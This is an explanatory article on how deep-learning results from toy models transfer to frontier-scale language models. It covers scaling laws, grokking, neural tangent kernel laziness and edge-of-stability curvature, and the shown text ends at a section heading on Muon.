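# What separates toy-model results that transfer to frontier scale from those that fail

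## What is a toy model, and when has its result transferred?

In deep learning research, a toy model is a network, task or equation simplified until researchers can solve it or test it exhaustively. Deep learning fits neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers called parameters or weights, to data. The largest networks have hundreds of billions of parameters and learn from trillions of words and word fragments. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) notes that developers can usually afford to train a network that large only once. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experiments before that run now account for most of the cost of developing a model. Researchers therefore study small networks and hope that the findings hold for large ones.

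A result transfers when a claim about a toy model proves true of a large model trained in the usual way. Frontier scale means the scale of the largest models now being trained. Some results have transferred. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 language models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and concluded that Gopher, a model of 280 billion parameters, was four times too large for the amount of compute used to train it. They then used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, a model of 70 billion parameters, on four times as much data, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. Other findings have held only under the conditions of the small experiment.

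### How a network trains

Training usually starts from random weights. The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network does on some data. For a language model it is the average of −log(probability), where the probability is the one the model assigned to the token that actually came next; a token is a word or a piece of one. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight rises. A gradient step moves all the weights a short way in the opposite direction. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write the rule as

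θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

where θ stands for all the weights, t counts the steps, L is the loss and η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step.

A batch is the set of examples used to compute one gradient. It is the whole training set in full-batch training and a small random sample in minibatch training, so each minibatch step follows a noisy estimate of the true gradient. An epoch is one pass over the training data. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, which favours solutions with small weights. The learning rate, the batch size and the strength of the weight decay are hyperparameters, which are settings that someone chooses before training. Hyperparameters and the number of epochs make up the training regime, the conditions that determine which dynamics occur.

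Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads and a feed-forward network. For every position in the text, an attention head scores that position and the earlier ones, then gathers information from them in proportion to the scores. The feed-forward network processes each position separately.

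### Four kinds of toy model

The most drastic simplification is an equation that a researcher can solve on paper. A deep linear network is the standard example:

f(x) = W_L ⋯ W_2 W_1 x

Here x is the input and each W is a matrix of weights. A product of matrices is itself a matrix, so the extra layers add nothing to what the network can compute. Training still behaves in a nonlinear way, because the factors multiply one another. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, split the task of a three-layer network into modes, independent patterns that link inputs to outputs, each with a strength s. Let u be the amount of a mode that the network has learned so far. For uncorrelated inputs, a small learning rate and a suitable starting point,

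τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. While u is close to zero, the right-hand side is close to zero as well, and learning sits on a plateau. Growth then accelerates and stops when u reaches s. The time needed is roughly proportional to 1/s, so the network picks up a pattern of twice the strength in about half the time. Saxe and colleagues compared the solution with a simulated network of tanh neurons, whose output flattens at its extremes, on 32 input patterns. The curves matched reasonably well, though they cautioned that the match probably depends on the problem.

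A small network trained on a synthetic task, such as modular addition, is one step closer to practice. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads to add two numbers and return the remainder after division by 113. There are only 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, so they could check every answer. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, had earlier trained a transformer of about 400,000 parameters on similar tasks. In one run, the network fitted its training examples in under a thousand steps but took close to a million to do as well on examples held back from training. Power and colleagues named this late generalization grokking.

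Other researchers keep the network small but use real data. Thousands of research projects a year use CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes (Jordan, 2024, *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*). Photographs have an irregularity that modular addition lacks, but sorting them into ten classes is very different from predicting text. The dataset is also small enough for full-batch training, which is impractical on trillions of tokens.

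The toy model most like a full-scale language model is the smallest member of the same model family, because it has the same architecture as the larger members and learns from the same kind of text. A small training run made to predict the outcome of a large one is called a proxy run. Lourie and colleagues estimated scaling behaviour on models of 4 to 34 million parameters, validated the estimates on models of 67 to 134 million and tested them at 268 million. Their 4-million-parameter models trained in under an hour on a single graphics processor.

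These four kinds serve different purposes. Simon and colleagues value solvable equations mainly for revealing phenomena and mechanisms to look for in realistic networks, and they grant that these equations are primitive compared with a large language model. A proxy run has the narrower purpose of getting the large run right.

### The usual recipe for a large language model

Developers start with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token over a very large body of text. They use minibatches and an adaptive optimizer, which gives each weight its own step size. Adam, the best known, sets these step sizes using running averages of each weight's gradient and of the gradient's square. AdamW adds weight decay to Adam. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reports a weight decay of 0.1 for one stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model with a billion parameters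 from the Allen Institute for AI.

Most pretraining data passes through the model about once. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues trained on fewer tokens than their corpus contained. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports pretraining open models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens from a mix of 6 trillion.

The learning rate rises during a short warm-up and falls later. Hoffmann and colleagues lowered it by a factor of ten over the run, and got the best final loss when the decay lasted roughly as long as training. Some newer schedules lower it only near the end. For example, the baselines in *ArchSpace* (2026) warm up for 2,000 updates and reduce the learning rate to 10% of its peak over the last 20% of updates.

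After pretraining, the Olmo 3 models went through 100 billion tokens of midtraining, on data chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and code, and then 50 or 100 billion tokens of training for long documents. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. It commonly begins with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, continues with preference optimization on pairs of better and worse answers, and ends with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful answers. *WildTrace* (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 with two epochs of supervised fine-tuning, one of preference optimization and 450 steps of reinforcement learning. So language model training does include repeated passes over the same data, but on much smaller datasets than the pretraining corpus.

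Nanda and colleagues also used AdamW in their modular-addition runs, but those runs otherwise share little with this recipe. The right-hand column below combines settings from the Olmo models.

| | Modular addition | Large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | about 3,830 pairs of numbers | up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining |
| Passes over the data | 40,000 | about one in pretraining, two in supervised fine-tuning |
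| Data behind each update | the whole training set | a minibatch |
| Weight decay | 1 | 0.1 |
| Later stages | none | midtraining, long documents, post-training |

### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives the loss as a function of parameters, data or compute. Hoffmann and colleagues popularized this form:

L(p,d) = e + A/p^a + B/d^b

Here p is the number of parameters and d the number of training tokens. The constant e is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal model would have because text is never fully predictable. The term A/p^a is the added loss from having a finite number of parameters, and B/d^b is the added loss from training on a finite number of tokens. Researchers estimate e, A, B, a and b from the final losses of many training runs.

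The published constants needed correction. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a figure and refitted the formula, obtaining e = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. For a model with 70 million parameters trained on 1.4 billion tokens, these values give a loss of 1.82 + 0.90 + 0.94, or about 3.66. With a thousand times as many parameters and tokens, which is Chinchilla's size, the loss is 1.82 + 0.08 + 0.08, or about 1.97. About half of the small model's loss is reducible, compared with less than a tenth of the large one's. A large model may therefore have little room for an improvement that looks substantial in a small one.

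The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute, C, between model size and training tokens. Training takes roughly 6pd arithmetic operations, so a larger model must train on fewer tokens. The loss is lowest where a·A/p^a equals b·B/d^b, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters therefore changes with compute as C^((a−b)/(a+b)). *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) points out that if a and b are nearly equal, the exponent is close to zero and the ratio hardly changes. The corrected constants give about 20 tokens per parameter, which is the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla, but the constants they published implied about 70. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the error to a fitting program that had stopped too early and to rounding, which made it worse.

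### Four claims that can transfer separately

A paper about a toy model often makes several claims, for example that a phenomenon occurs, that a certain mechanism explains it, that some method beats the standard one, and that a quantity will take a certain value. Any of these can hold at large scale while the others fail.

Scaling laws show that a phenomenon can transfer to larger models even when the numbers measured on smaller ones do not. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues reported that the loss of language models falls as a power law with scale, and later work confirmed this. They also advised developers with ten times the compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, or roughly 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. Many of the 2020 runs used models under 100 million parameters,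 and all used the same fixed learning-rate schedule. Between the two papers, developers trained several very large models on too little data.

Even in toy models, observing grokking, a late and sudden rise in test accuracy, does not establish what caused it. Nanda and colleagues attributed the rise to weight decay, which removes memorized answers after the network has formed a general method, and they saw no grokking without regularization (weight decay or another pressure towards simpler solutions). Yet Power and colleagues had produced their most extreme example without weight decay, in a run of up to a million steps. Weight decay may speed up a process that can also happen without it, or the two experiments may have different causes. In either case, observing late generalization in a large model would not by itself confirm the explanation from modular addition.

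A method can work before anyone can explain why. Adam and Muon, a newer optimizer, consistently outperform plain stochastic gradient descent on large language models, and Simon and colleagues list the reason among the field's open questions. A recommendation can also suit only the toy setting. Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the data their network needed, compared with most other interventions. That is a large benefit when a network has to learn a rule from a few thousand examples, but it gives no direct reason to raise the weight decay of a model that is trained on most of its text only once.

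The claims also need different tests. Measuring a phenomenon in a large model is enough to establish that it occurs. To test a mechanism, researchers need to remove the supposed cause and see whether the effect goes away. They need to compare a method with a tuned baseline, meaning the standard method after an equally thorough hyperparameter search. They need to predict a number before the large run, because a formula with five free constants can fit past runs well and still extrapolate badly.

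### How far the tests reach

Few of these tests have taken place at frontier scale. The companies that train the largest models generally don't release the weights, data or training details, so outside researchers cannot repeat a run with one condition changed. Most public tests use open models with at most 10 billion parameters. Chinchilla, with 70 billion, was an exception, and it came from inside a company, DeepMind.

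Open models do allow close study within that range. The Olmo 3 release includes the training data for its 7 and 32 billion parameter models. For OLMo 2 1B, the institute also published checkpoints from the middle of training, with their optimizer state. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* started its own run of the next training stage from one of these checkpoints.

A model with several hundred billion parameters still has more than ten times as many as a 7-billion-parameter model, and the gap in compute is larger. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the scaling formula by fitting it to the lower-compute runs in the original Chinchilla data and using it to predict the higher-compute ones. The predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened.

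## Do results hold when a network's features change during training?

The neural tangent kernel approximates a whole neural network with an equation researchers can solve. It assumes that the network's features barely change during training, but networks that perform well on hard tasks usually change their features a lot. Features are the quantities that the hidden layers compute from the input, such as the presence of an edge in a photograph. The kernel had looked like a toy model that would fit better at larger scale because it becomes more accurate as each layer gets more neurons, and large language models have many neurons per layer.

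### How the approximation works

Let θ₀ be the weights at the start of training. While the weights stay close to θ₀, the output for an input x is approximately

f(θ, x) ≈ f(θ₀, x) + ∇f(θ₀, x) · (θ − θ₀)

where ∇f(θ₀, x) lists how fast the output changes as each weight changes. The right-hand side is the network's linearization. It is a linear function of the weights, although it can still depend on x in a complicated way. The neural tangent kernel combines the gradients for two inputs:

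K(x, x′) = ∇f(θ₀, x) · ∇f(θ₀, x′)

When the kernel K(x, x′) is large, a training step that raises the output for x also raises it for x′. If K stays constant, it determines the whole course of training. With squared error as the loss, the errors on the training examples split into independent patterns, and each pattern shrinks exponentially at its own fixed rate. In the deep linear network of Saxe and colleagues, each mode instead sits on a plateau before learning accelerates, which doesn't happen with a constant kernel.

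In an ordinary network, the kernel K changes as the weights move. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that this change disappears in fully connected networks as the hidden layers become infinitely wide. In that limit, K is the same fixed function at random initialization and throughout training. That function depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the initial weights.

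The proof relies on a factor of 1/√n in front of each layer's weighted sums, where n is the number of neurons feeding into the layer. Suppose the output is 1/√n times the sum of n neurons' contributions, and training has to raise it by 1. If each contribution rises by 1/√n, the sum rises by √n and the output rises by 1. With 10,000 neurons, each contribution has to rise by only 0.01. Each neuron changes so little that the gradients hardly change and the linearization stays accurate. This is called the lazy regime. In the alternative, feature learning, the internal representations change substantially.

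### Why output scale matters more than width

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, argued that the scale of a model's output causes lazy training, in which the weights barely move, and that width matters only through this scale. If a model's output starts at zero and a researcher multiplies it by a large constant, a tiny movement of the weights is enough to reach the target, so training finishes before the gradients change much. Almost any model with smooth outputs can train lazily this way, even one with few parameters. A very wide network can avoid laziness if its output is scaled by 1/n instead of 1/√n, where n is the width, because each neuron then has to move by an amount that does not shrink as the network widens.

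A network with a single hidden neuron shows the effect while the width stays the same:

f = a·u·v·x

Here u is the first-layer weight, v is the second-layer weight and a is a fixed output scale. Take one training example, x = 1 with a target of 1, and start from u = 1 and v = 0, so that the output starts at zero. The loss is ½(auv − 1)². Write r for the error, auv − 1. Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with extremely small steps, gives

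du/dt = −a·r·v and dv/dt = −a·r·u

The rate of change of u² is 2u·du/dt, and that of v² is 2v·dv/dt. Both equal −2a·r·u·v, so u² − v² keeps its starting value of 1. The kernel for this example is a²(u² + v²), and the factor u² + v² also starts at 1. At the end of training auv = 1, which means that uv = 1/a. It follows that

(u² + v²)² = (u² − v²)² + 4u²v² = 1 + 4/a²

and the kernel factor ends at √(1 + 4/a²).

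| Output scale a | Final u | Final v | Final kernel factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.272 | 0.786 | 2.236 |
| 10 | 1.005 | 0.100 | 1.020 |
| 100 | 1.00005 | 0.010 | 1.0002 |

All three networks fit the example perfectly. The feature is the hidden neuron's value, u·x. It grows by 27% when a is 1 and by 0.005% when a is 100.

Reducing the starting error has the same effect as increasing the output scale. For a target of y, the kernel factor ends at √(1 + 4y²/a²), so a network with a = 1 and a target of 0.1 also finishes at 1.020. Features change when the distance the weights must travel to remove the error is large relative to the distance over which the gradients stay roughly constant. A network that starts close to the right answers can therefore be lazy at an ordinary output scale. Chizat and colleagues give a general criterion: training is guaranteed to be lazy if the starting error times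 the size of the model's second derivatives, divided by the square of its first derivatives, is far below 1. In the example, this ratio is y/a.

According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), initialization scale, learning rate and width together determine whether a very wide network's features change during training or stay nearly fixed (the lazy regime). A network can also switch regimes during a run, and one proposed explanation of grokking is that the network leaves the lazy regime late.

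### Lazy and ordinary networks on images

Chizat and colleagues tested the lazy regime on CIFAR-10 with two standard image networks, VGG-11 and ResNet. They made the networks seven or eight times wider than usual, then multiplied the output by ten million to force lazy training. The lazy VGG-11 classified 61.7% of test images correctly, compared with 89.7% for the same network trained normally. For ResNet, the figures were 56.7% and 91.0%. Older methods with fixed features scored 82.3% and 84.2%, higher than either lazy network.

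Some of this gap arises because the lazy networks were hard to train. They got only 61.0% and 55.0% of their own training images right, although they had more than enough parameters to fit them all. Chizat and colleagues traced this to poor conditioning, meaning that some error patterns shrink far more slowly than others. They also cited a specially designed linearized network that had reached 77.4%. The experiment therefore shows that lazy training does not explain the accuracy of standard networks, but it overstates how much accuracy is lost by keeping features fixed.

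Comparing how fast error falls with more data gives firmer evidence. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, trained a convolutional network to tell dogs from horses in synthetic photographs. Test error fell roughly as n^(−β), where n is the number of training images. The exponent β was 0.307 for the network, 0.213 for the kernel of the infinitely wide network and 0.185 for the kernel of the finite network at its starting weights. At those rates, ten times the data cuts the network's error by about half, but the two kernels' errors by only 39% and 35%. The network kept its advantage when trained with triple or one-tenth the original learning rate, with full-batch gradients, or without momentum.

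They also varied the width. Their networks used the theoretical scaling, so at infinite width each had to match its kernel. With 4,000 training images, widening the network first lowered its error, which reached its minimum well before the infinite-width limit and then rose towards the kernel's error, as the theory predicted for that limit.

### Networks of different widths can learn the same features

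Small networks can be good guides to large ones if added width doesn't make networks lazier. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (Vyas, Atanasov et al., 2023) tested networks under maximal update parametrization, a set of scaling rules that keeps features changing at every width. Beyond a certain width, the networks had nearly the same loss curves and agreed in their predictions on individual examples and their internal representations. Language models also developed similar attention patterns. Networks under the neural tangent scaling did not show this consistency.

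The width a network needed to match much wider ones depended on the task. On CIFAR-5m, a set of about five million synthetic images, 128 channels per layer were nearly enough for a whole pass over the data. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, needed about 512. Transformers trained for one pass on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, needed a width of about 4,000. That is realistic for a large language model (GPT-3 goes up to 12,288) but far wider than most toy transformers.

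On ImageNet and on text, narrower networks matched the wider ones early in training and then fell behind. Averaging the outputs of many narrow networks did not close the gap, so random variation between runs was only part of the cause. Agreement across widths was also weaker with repeated passes over the data, where performance on the training set depended on width even in the widest networks tested. A small feature-learning network therefore predicts the early part of a large single-pass run better than it predicts the final loss.

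### The case for the lazy theory

Some objections from defenders of the lazy theory concern what it implies. "Frozen features" is a loose description even in the infinite limit. Jacot and colleagues noted that individual neurons change less as width grows, but their combined change remains large enough for the lower layers to contribute to learning. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, 2025) goes further and disputes the conclusion that hidden activations stay fixed in infinitely wide networks. These mathematical arguments don't change the gaps measured on images. Simon and colleagues make a more modest case, listing kernel regression beside deep linear networks among the solvable settings they value.

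*How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) analyses a solvable model in which feature learning improves the scaling exponent only on hard tasks. On easier tasks, a lazy network should improve with scale at the same rate as one that learns features, so the lazy theory could still predict the exponent correctly when features change, even if it got the mechanism wrong. The dogs-and-horses task shows that researchers cannot assume this for natural-looking data.

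Fine-tuning is the strongest case because a pretrained model often starts close to the right answers, which is the condition for laziness in the worked example. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) studied RoBERTa-base, a language model with about 125 million parameters, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per class. They turned each task into filling in a blank. For example, the model judged a film review by choosing between "great" and "terrible" to complete a sentence. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with kernel regression, which uses the gradients at the pretrained weights and leaves the network unchanged.

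Kernel regression consistently came close to fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks. On one set of film reviews, with 16 examples per class, it scored 88.3% and fine-tuning scored 89.0%. Good kernel accuracy does not prove that fine-tuning was lazy, so Malladi and colleagues also checked whether the linearized model recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning and whether the kernel stayed nearly the same. Eight tasks passed consistently. The researchers chose the thresholds by hand, and requiring only half of the improvement is lenient.

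The wording of the task also mattered. Without a fill-in-the-blank prompt, kernel regression trailed fine-tuning by up to 16 percentage points on tasks where the gap with a prompt was 3. On TREC, where the model classifies questions by type, the prompt was a single colon, and kernel regression scored 56.0% against 80.3% for fine-tuning. In Malladi and colleagues' explanation, a good prompt makes the task resemble pretraining, so the weights need to change little.

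### Recent evidence from language models

Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, tried to make fine-tuning lazier by penalizing movement away from the pretrained weights. They tested this on RoBERTa-base with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. On film reviews, a fairly strong penalty cut the distance from the starting weights from 2.52 to 0.34, while accuracy fell from 91.6% to 91.2%. The gap between the outputs of the fine-tuned model and its linearization shrank much less, from 2.79 to 2.30. A developer can apparently keep fine-tuning close to the pretrained weights with little loss of accuracy, but the linearization is still inexact, and the result doesn't show that fine-tuning without the penalty is lazy.

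Developers have reason to avoid laziness in pretraining. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, trained language models of 75 million to 1.9 billion parameters under rules that differ in how much they shrink the output each transformer layer adds to a running list of numbers. According to their theory, in very deep models with L layers, multiplying these additions by 1/√L leaves layers close to their linearization, while multiplying by 1/L keeps every layer learning features. At the largest size, the 1/L rule used 11.8% less compute than maximal update parametrization when both used their best shape, and 34.4% less in models with 179 layers. Some of the saving came from hyperparameters that remained suitable as depth increased, so these figures do not isolate the effect of laziness.

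### Which claims survived

Sufficiently wide networks in the 1/√n scaling do approach their linearization, and some fine-tuning comes close to it. Linearization fails as a general explanation of deep learning because ordinary training changes the features and benefits from doing so, but it remains plausible for small fine-tuning tasks that resemble pretraining. Lazy training performed much worse than normal training on images, although kernel regression nearly matched fine-tuning on many tasks with few examples. The predicted numbers were least accurate on the dogs-and-horses task, where the kernels' exponents were too low. That kernels give the correct exponent on easier tasks is still a prediction from a solvable model.

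Width was only one of the conditions for the theory to hold, so the expectation that larger networks would fit it better was mistaken. A result derived with a constant kernel can transfer to a large model if the model's kernel stays nearly constant during training, which researchers can check by measuring the kernel before and after.

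## Do full-batch results survive minibatch training?

With a constant kernel and squared error, the loss is a quadratic function of the weights, so its curvature stays constant during training. When features change, the curvature usually changes too. In small networks trained on the whole dataset at every step, researchers found that the curvature climbs to the highest value the learning rate allows and stays there. Large language models train on minibatches with adaptive optimizers, and under those conditions the curvature measured in the original experiments does not settle at that value, although other measures of curvature often do.

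### The stability limit

Take a single weight x with loss ½λx², where λ is the curvature. The gradient is λx, so each step of gradient descent gives

x(t+1) = (1 − ηλ) · x(t)

The error shrinks only while the factor 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, so the curvature λ must stay below 2/η. With η = 0.1, the limit is 20. A curvature of 19 gives a factor of −0.9, so each step overshoots the minimum but lands closer to it. A curvature of 21 gives a factor of −1.1, so the error grows tenfold in about 24 steps.

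With many weights, the curvature is a matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian. The error along each of its eigenvectors follows the same formula, with the matching eigenvalue as λ. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness. If it exceeds the limit, gradient descent on a quadratic diverges, even if the error shrinks along every other eigenvector.

### Curvature in small full-batch networks

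Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, tracked the sharpness of small networks during full-batch training. In a network with two hidden layers of 200 tanh neurons, trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at a very small learning rate, sharpness rose for almost all of training. They called this progressive sharpening. In a VGG network trained with extremely small steps, sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. Keeping that run under the stability limit, which is 2 divided by the learning rate, would require a learning rate below 0.0009.

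At η = 0.01 the limit is 200. When the small network's sharpness reached 200, the weights began to oscillate along the steepest direction, and the swings grew as the quadratic formula predicts. The loss spiked after about 215 steps. Training then entered the edge of stability, where the loss resumed its long-term fall with short-term ups and downs, and the sharpness hovered at or just above 200.

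Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through a run to test whether it was limiting the sharpness. The sharpness immediately began rising and stopped near the new limit of 300. Learning rates small enough to avoid the edge exist, but training with them is slow. One such run took 3,700 steps, compared with 1,000 at a larger rate. Progressive sharpening was weaker in wider and shallower networks and on easier tasks. The width result fits the lazy regime, where curvature hardly changes.

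### Why training doesn't diverge

On a quadratic, nothing stops the oscillation, because the curvature is the same everywhere. In a network, a large swing can move the weights to where the curvature is lower. This can happen in the one-neuron network from the previous section, with output uv, target 1 and error r = uv − 1. At a perfect fit, the sharpness is u² + v². Gradient flow keeps u² − v² constant, but a gradient descent step with learning rate η multiplies it by 1 − η²r². Oscillation therefore brings u² and v² closer together, which lowers the sharpness of the solution.

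Suppose that η = 0.5, so the limit is 4, and training starts from u = 2 and v = 0.6. Gradient flow would reach a perfect fit with a sharpness of 4.15, but that fit is unstable under gradient descent because its sharpness is above the limit. Under gradient descent, the error alternates in sign, grows from 0.2 to about 0.25 and then shrinks to zero. Training ends at a perfect fit with a sharpness of about 3.7.

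This example has no progressive sharpening to push the curvature back up, so its sharpness finishes well below the limit of 2/η. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) noted that simple models such as matrix factorization often finish further below the limit than real networks do. They constructed another simple function whose sharpness ends just below 2/η, as in real networks, and proved why this happens for a large region of starting points.

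### Momentum and Adam

Momentum adds a fraction β of the previous step to the current one. In full-batch training, this raises the sharpness limit to (2 + 2β)/η, or 3.8/η at the common setting β = 0.9. Cohen and colleagues saw the sharpness settle at this higher limit.

Because Adam gives each weight its own step size, the relevant curvature is the preconditioned sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of

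P^(−1/2) H P^(−1/2)

where H is the Hessian and P is a diagonal matrix of the divisors that set those step sizes. Adam's form of momentum averages gradients instead of adding them up, which makes the limit (2 + 2β₁)/((1 − β₁)η), where β₁ is its momentum setting. At β₁ = 0.9 this is 38/η. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, found the preconditioned sharpness settling at this value in several kinds of image network trained with full-batch Adam. AdamW and other adaptive methods settled at or just above their own limits.

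Even in full-batch training, one consequence of the 2021 result did not carry over to Adam. Plain gradient descent cannot stay in sharply curved regions, but under Adam the unscaled sharpness usually kept rising because the divisors adjusted to compensate. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam* suggests that this ability to stay in sharper regions, together with the higher limit from momentum, may be why Adam is so forgiving to use.

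*A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives the increase from momentum alone as a factor of (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁), which is 19 at β₁ = 0.9.

### What minibatches change

The 2021 paper already cautioned that sharpness does not level off at a fixed value under stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the minibatch version of gradient descent. A model with two weights, x and y, shows why. Its loss is ½λx² on one of two training examples and ½λy² on the other. The full-batch loss is their average, so its curvature is λ/2 in each direction. With η = 0.1 and λ = 21, the full-batch sharpness is 10.5, far below the limit of 20, and full-batch training converges almost immediately. With one example per batch, each step multiplies either x or y by −1.1, so training diverges.

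Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, proposed a measure that accounts for this:

batch sharpness = E[gᵀHg] / E[‖g‖²]

Here g and H are the gradient and Hessian of the loss on one random minibatch, and E is the average over minibatches. Batch sharpness measures how strongly a minibatch's loss curves along its own gradient. In the two-example model it is 21, which correctly indicates instability.

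In image networks trained with SGD, batch sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there across the batch sizes and learning rates (η) tested. Full-batch sharpness levelled off at a lower value, especially with smaller batches. Above a certain batch size, it approached the value reached in full-batch training. These results don't show whether flatter solutions perform better on new data.

Minibatch noise makes the weights oscillate even on a gently curved loss, so a plateau does not prove that training is near instability. Andreyev and Beneventano therefore raised the learning rate or shrank the batch during training, and the loss spiked only if batch sharpness had already reached 2/η. Full-batch sharpness could not explain the spikes, since it was below the limit before and after the change.

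They also tested a common simplification that treats SGD as full-batch training with random noise added to the gradient. Gaussian noise did not reproduce the lower plateau, even when its variance for each weight matched SGD's. Randomly reweighting the training examples did reproduce it, because reweighting also varies the curvature from step to step. These experiments covered only image classification, without momentum or Adam.

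Momentum's full-batch effect on sharpness reverses when batches are small. Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that batch sharpness settles near 2(1 + β)/η with large batches but near 2(1 − β)/η with small ones. At β = 0.9, these are 3.8/η and 0.2/η, so momentum permits more curvature than plain SGD with large batches and much less with small ones. Much practical training on CIFAR-10 falls in the broad transition between the two.

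### Curvature in a 7-billion-parameter model

Measuring the sharpness of a large language model takes a lot of compute and requires second derivatives, which some fast attention software does not support. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) use a measure that takes less compute, called critical sharpness. They take the optimizer's next update and search for the smallest learning rate, η_c, at which that update would raise the loss. The critical sharpness is 2/η_c, and finding it usually takes five or six evaluations of the loss.

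Critical sharpness depends on the direction of the update, so it can miss curvature in other directions. In an image network trained on full batches, it stayed nearly flat early in training and then jumped to the stability limit, while ordinary sharpness rose gradually. It tracked sharpness more closely in GPT-style transformers trained with AdamW. In those models, preconditioned sharpness fell during warm-up, stayed at the stability limit while the learning rate was constant, and rose when the rate decayed. Critical sharpness followed the same pattern, slightly below the limit.

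Kalra and colleagues then measured published checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, from 4 trillion tokens of pretraining and 50 billion of midtraining. Critical sharpness fell quickly at first, then rose through the rest of both stages. This is evidence of progressive sharpening at 7 billion parameters, but it does not show that the model trained at the edge of stability. The learning rate fell for almost the whole run, which raised the stability limit on curvature. Critical sharpness would rise whether curvature kept up with that limit or lagged far behind it.

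Kalra and colleagues also used the measure to calculate how far an update on a mixture of mathematics and pretraining data could go before it raised the loss on other tasks. The calculation suggested using about 70% pretraining data. In training runs of a billion tokens, about 60% gave a good balance between improving at mathematics and retaining general knowledge.

### Where language models reach the edge

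Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested for the edge more directly in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* They trained language models of 43 to 787 million parameters, mainly with AdamW, and examined over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 runs. At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss on each minibatch with its local quadratic approximation and simulated training at a range of learning rates. They considered the model to be at the edge if the simulation stayed bounded at learning rates below roughly the one actually used and diverged at higher ones.

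Cai and colleagues first had to remove another source of instability. Where the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue λ, the loss curves downwards, and every step multiplies the distance travelled in that direction by 1 + η|λ|, which exceeds 1 at any learning rate η. For λ = −1, tenfold growth takes about 24 steps at η = 0.1 and about 231 at η = 0.01, so a lower rate only slows the growth. Real training still remained stable. After warm-up, the most negative eigenvalue was typically no more than a tenth the size of the largest positive one, a condition they call the edge of convexity and observed throughout their pretraining experiments. For the stability test, they added just enough upward curvature to cancel the negative curvature.

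The edge of stability was common but not universal. Training spent more time there with batches of 512 and 1,024 than with 256, and below a threshold batch size the simulations stayed bounded at every learning rate tested. Across five datasets, this threshold tended to be higher where larger batches could be used without hurting the final loss. Models also left the edge when the learning rate decayed. They returned after some cuts, but after a large enough cut they did not return before the run ended. A very high peak learning rate of 0.04 took training past the edge. The estimated limit then averaged only about a tenth of the rate in use, and the final loss was worse.

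The dependence on learning rate also appears in small networks. In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained image networks with ten optimizers at a batch size of 4,096. At the lowest learning rates, sharpness fell instead of rising, and the choice of optimizer hardly mattered. But every run lasted 200,000 steps, so the slowest ones reduced the loss only a little. Cohen and colleagues trained at a small learning rate until the network fitted its data, and they saw sharpness rise. The lack of sharpening at low rates may therefore be partly due to unfinished training.

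### Muon separates effects that used to coincide

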